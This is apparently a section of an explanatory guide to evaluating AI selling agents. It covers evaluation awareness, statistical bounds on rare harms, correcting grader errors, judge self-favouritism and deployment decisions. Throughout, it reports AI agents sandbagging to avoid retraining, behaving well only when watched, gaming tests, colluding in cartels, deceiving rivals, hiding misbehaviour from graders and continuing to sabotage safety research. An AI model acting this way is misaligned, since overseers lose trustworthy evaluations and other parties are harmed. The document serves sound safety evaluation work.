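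The measures can also contradict each other. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness than recent models on one measure and less on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so evaluators should report them separately instead of as one total.

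An evaluator who asks the seller agent to tell simulated sales from real ones should use records that the same agent produced. If the real and simulated records come from different models, the agent may be noticing only a difference in style. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and that every judge found conversations written by Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

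An agent's awareness that it is being tested can make a capability test understate or overstate what it can do, and a propensity test understate or overstate how likely it is to cause harm. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the two errors that make the agent look safer than it is, and Li and colleagues mention all four.

| | Agent looks safer than it is | Agent looks more dangerous than it is |
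|---|---|---|
| **Capability test** | It holds back to avoid scrutiny or retraining | It uses its knowledge of the test to cheat, and gets credit for a skill it lacks |
| **Propensity test** | It behaves well because somebody is watching | It breaks rules because it thinks nobody can get hurt |

For capability tests, evaluators can fine-tune the agent and search the transcripts for cheating. For propensity tests, they can change how realistic the simulated market is and keep everything else the same. Suppose the agent joins cartels in 4% of ordinary simulated markets and 12% of markets rebuilt from a real shop's records. Then 4% probably underestimates how often it would join cartels once deployed, and 12% may too. A similar rate in both versions would be more reassuring, although the agent might have recognised both as tests.

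With access to the weights, the evaluator can also suppress the internal signals linked to test awareness and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The evaluator needs to suppress meaningless signals too, as a control. When Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.8, suppressing one meaningless signal reduced the model's voiced awareness of being tested about as much as suppressing the real ones did. A drop in voiced awareness alone therefore doesn't show that the agent believes it is in the real world.

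### Testing something other than the deployed agent

Some safety tests only ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would act. A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and usually offers a short list of answers. A deployed agent has to find the relevant facts among emails, files and old messages, can take many different actions, and sees the results before acting again. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count MACHIAVELLI, the collection of adventure games described earlier, as a questionnaire. They admit that the evidence so far is preliminary and nobody has settled how well answers predict actions.

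The safest course is to test the whole product. If customers will get the seller agent with a memory, a payment account and a particular set of instructions, the final tests should include all three. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly notes that performance varies a lot with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise.

### Harm that is too rare to see

Suppose the agent commits no harmful act in 300 independent games. If it did harm in a share p of all games, the chance of seeing none in n games would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

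p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent does nothing harmful in 300 test games, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful behavior is about 1% per game. At that rate, about 1,000 of 100,000 encounters after deployment would be harmful. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 games with no harmful behavior.

A few observed failures raise the bound. In one of AISI's tests, Opus 5 was given a transcript in which it had already begun to compromise safety research, and had to continue from there. Anthropic reports that it actively carried on compromising the research in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.13%. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/n, compared with 3/n for no failures. So if the samples were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.42%. Mythos 5 carried on in 13.6% of samples in the same test, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

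Evaluators can easily overestimate how many independent observations they have. An agent that is honest at the start of a game will probably stay honest throughout, so 300 clean messages from 10 games may be no better than 10 observations. The evaluator should count games instead of messages, and for 10 clean games the upper bound on the share of games with a dishonest message is 26%. If 300 games came from only 10 scenarios, even the number of games may overstate the number of independent observations.

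The bound also applies only to games like the ones in the test. Suppose a supply shortage occurs in 1% of real markets, and the agent does serious harm in 20% of shortages. It then does serious harm in 0.2% of markets. A test of 300 ordinary games would include about three shortages, and there is a 55% chance that the evaluator would see no serious harm. The evaluator could learn more by running 100 games with a shortage in each, then multiplying the rate of harm by how often shortages occur in real markets. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. It also assumes that shortages happen by chance, but a malicious user could cause one or wait for one.

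### Checking the grader

People can't feasibly read thousands of games, so evaluators usually have a language model grade most of them. Ordinary code can catch many of the seller agent's false claims about costs, but a model is more useful for judging threats, hints and misleading statements that are literally true.

Even an accurate grader can give a misleading total. Suppose 20 of 1,000 games contain deception, and the grader catches 90% of deceptive games but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag 18 deceptive games and 49 honest ones, which makes the rate of deception look like 6.7% instead of 2%. If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

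true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

To find the catch rate, people have to read games that the grader didn't flag. If they read 200 of the 933 unflagged games and find no deception, the rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the formula for rare events, or about 14 missed games. The grader might then have caught only 18 of 32 deceptive games. The evaluator can also plant games with known lies, but obvious lies will make the grader look better than it is. At least two people should grade some of the same games, because a grader can't be expected to match human judgement where people disagree.

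The evaluator should repeat this check for every version of the agent. Suppose the starting model deceives in 20% of games and the grader catches 90% of those cases, while the trained agent deceives in 30% of games but so subtly that the grader catches only half. The measured deception rate would fall from 18% to 15%, and the company would conclude that training had made the agent more honest.

If a company trains an agent with the same grader it uses in the final tests, the agent may learn to hide misbehaviour from that grader. Anderson argues that adding a grader to training doesn't remove the incentive to misbehave as long as misbehaviour still earns reward. The final tests should therefore use a grader that played no part in training.

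When one model is both judge and target, it might also favour its own work or, if it is deceptive, cover for a copy of itself. The evidence on favouritism is fairly reassuring for newer models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models gave higher marks to transcripts labelled as Claude's. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias.

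Shared blind spots worry me less than they would if nobody could test for them, but that test says nothing about them.

A model that doesn't classify a remark as misleading when writing it may make the same judgment when grading it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* raises a related concern about Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to help debug the tests used to evaluate it, and describes this circularity as acknowledged but unresolved. Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Opus 5 used another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, as the judge. A stronger check would be to have people and another company's model grade a sample of games, then examine every game on which the graders disagree.

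### Results that look worse than they are

Evaluators can also mistake harmless behaviour for a threat if they count flagged transcripts without reading them. The search for sandbagging in Opus 5 produced 18 transcripts that the grader rated at least slightly suspicious or strange. Anthropic found that in 16 of them, the model had discovered a way to score more points by gaming the test and chose not to use it.

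Role-play causes similar mistakes, because playing a ruthless trader or an impostor on request is better evidence of capability than of propensity. Pressure in the prompt also affects how a result should be interpreted. According to *Andon Labs*, the instructions for Mythos Preview's Vending-Bench Arena runs included a threat to shut down agents that made too little money, so some of its aggression may have been a response to that threat.

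To tell these cases apart, the evaluator should ask whether the rules allowed the behaviour and whether the people or agents it affected had agreed to those rules. The evaluator can also vary the instructions, as in the cartel tests, by removing the role or the threat in one version and forbidding the behaviour in another. If the behaviour disappears in both versions, the original result is only weak evidence of a harmful propensity.

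A skill may also add little to what people can already do. CSIS proposes calling a capability dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a plausible path to harm more than a particular user's existing tools do. A shop owner can already arrange a cartel with three phone calls. The seller agent adds a serious danger if it can do this in hundreds of markets at once, or conceal it better. The evaluator could ask consenting volunteers to organise cartels in simulated markets, with and without the agent's help, and compare the results.

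### What published tests cover

Few published tests would help with the seller agent. A literature search covering work up to about spring 2025 found 32 papers that evaluated several interacting language-model agents. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination and only 5 measured collusion, all using party games. Some papers were counted under more than one type of failure. Three papers tested persuasion, one autonomy and one AI research, and none covered cyberattacks or biological weapons. The counts are approximate because a language model made the first selection and only one person sorted the results. They also leave out newer work, such as the influence experiments by Smith, Guo and colleagues.

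System cards have a similar gap. Anderson claims that the only multi-agent evaluations in any system card are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5, but Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.6 also included a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts online. Both BrowseComp and the multi-agent capability tests in the Opus 5 card measure how well a team of agents does useful work. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 also checks whether the model will help when a prompt, supposedly from another AI, asks it to undermine a safety measure. This is relevant to collusion, but it doesn't require several agents to interact over time.

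So Anderson's claim is wrong as a count but mostly right about dangerous capabilities. Even less information is public about finished products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in a public index have their own system cards, and that much of the missing information concerns safety and how agents interact with their surroundings.

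Company safety frameworks cover when to test in more detail than they cover multi-agent tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The risk thresholds in Anthropic's Opus 5 card concern chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. An agent could be very good at coercing its competitors without crossing the weapons or automated research thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticizes company frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

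### Whether to release the seller agent

The company should avoid those weaknesses by choosing its thresholds, and the person who will apply them, before it sees the results. Suppose, in this invented case, that it calls a capability high if the agent, after strong elicitation, misleads or coerces any kind of rival in more than 20% of games. It calls a propensity low only if the 95% upper bound on the behavior's rate is below 1 in 1,000 games, which requires at least 3,000 games without the behavior. It counts a skill as transferring if the skill also appears in tests outside the training market.

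The deployment setting affects the decision because the company can't control everyone the agent meets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the other two, safety depends increasingly on rules and infrastructure that no single company controls.

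| Capability | Propensity | Transfer | Deployment setting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | None found | Any setting that the tests covered | Release and monitor |
| **Apparently low, after weak elicitation or signs of holding back** | Low | Unknown | Any | Test more |
| **Low** | High | Any | Any | Test more and find the cause, since a better model or tool could make its attempts succeed |
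| **High** | Low | None found | The company controls the instructions and the agent's contacts | Release with restrictions |
| **High** | Low, or high only under some instructions | Found | The company controls the instructions and the agent's contacts | Restrict to a supervised pilot |
| **High** | Low, or high only under some instructions | Found | Any user can give instructions, or the agent meets strangers | Refuse this setting |
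| **High** | High even when the rules forbid it | Any | Any contact with outsiders | Refuse and retrain |

Suppose the seller agent misleads its partner in 30% of warehouse negotiations, joins cartels in 80% of markets when told only to maximise profit, and joins them in 5% when its instructions forbid it. Its capability is high and transfers. The 5% rate is far above the company's limit and would mean 5,000 cartels in 100,000 markets. Under its own rules, the company must therefore refuse to deploy the agent.

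The company could return to the halfway checkpoint, which misled others outside the market in only 17% of tests, and test whether clear instructions keep it out of cartels. If that version passes the propensity test, a supervised pilot might be reasonable. The agent would serve only one shop in each area, couldn't message rivals, and would need a person to approve every contract. Blocking messages wouldn't be enough by itself, because Anthropic's pricing agents colluded by reading a public list.

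### When to test again

A decision applies only to the agent and setting that the evaluator tested. CSIS recommends evaluating models regularly and reassessing them after any material change in performance. Changes to the seller agent's surroundings are also a reason to reassess it.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **New co-players** | They may be easier to exploit, or share conventions that make collusion possible | Games with the new agents, including mixed groups |
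| **Longer memory** | The agent can build a reputation, keep grudges and plan across many sales | Long games, with tests for coercion and dependence |
| **New tools or permissions** | A threat or plan that the agent couldn't carry out may become possible | Capability tests with the tools, and the measures of power |
| **Further learning** | The agent may acquire new skills, or learn to hide old ones | The full set, with fresh scenarios and a newly checked grader |
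| **New instructions or a new underlying model** | Both capability and propensity may change | The full set for a new model, and at least the propensity tests for new instructions |

Other firms can update their agents without telling anyone, so the company won't always know when its co-players change. It should repeat a small set of tests on a schedule and investigate if rivals' losses or buyers' prices suddenly rise.

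Learning from live sales needs the most care because every update produces a slightly different agent and profit is again the reward. The company could keep the deployed version fixed while a separate copy learns from its sales records, and replace the deployed version only after the copy passes the full set of tests.
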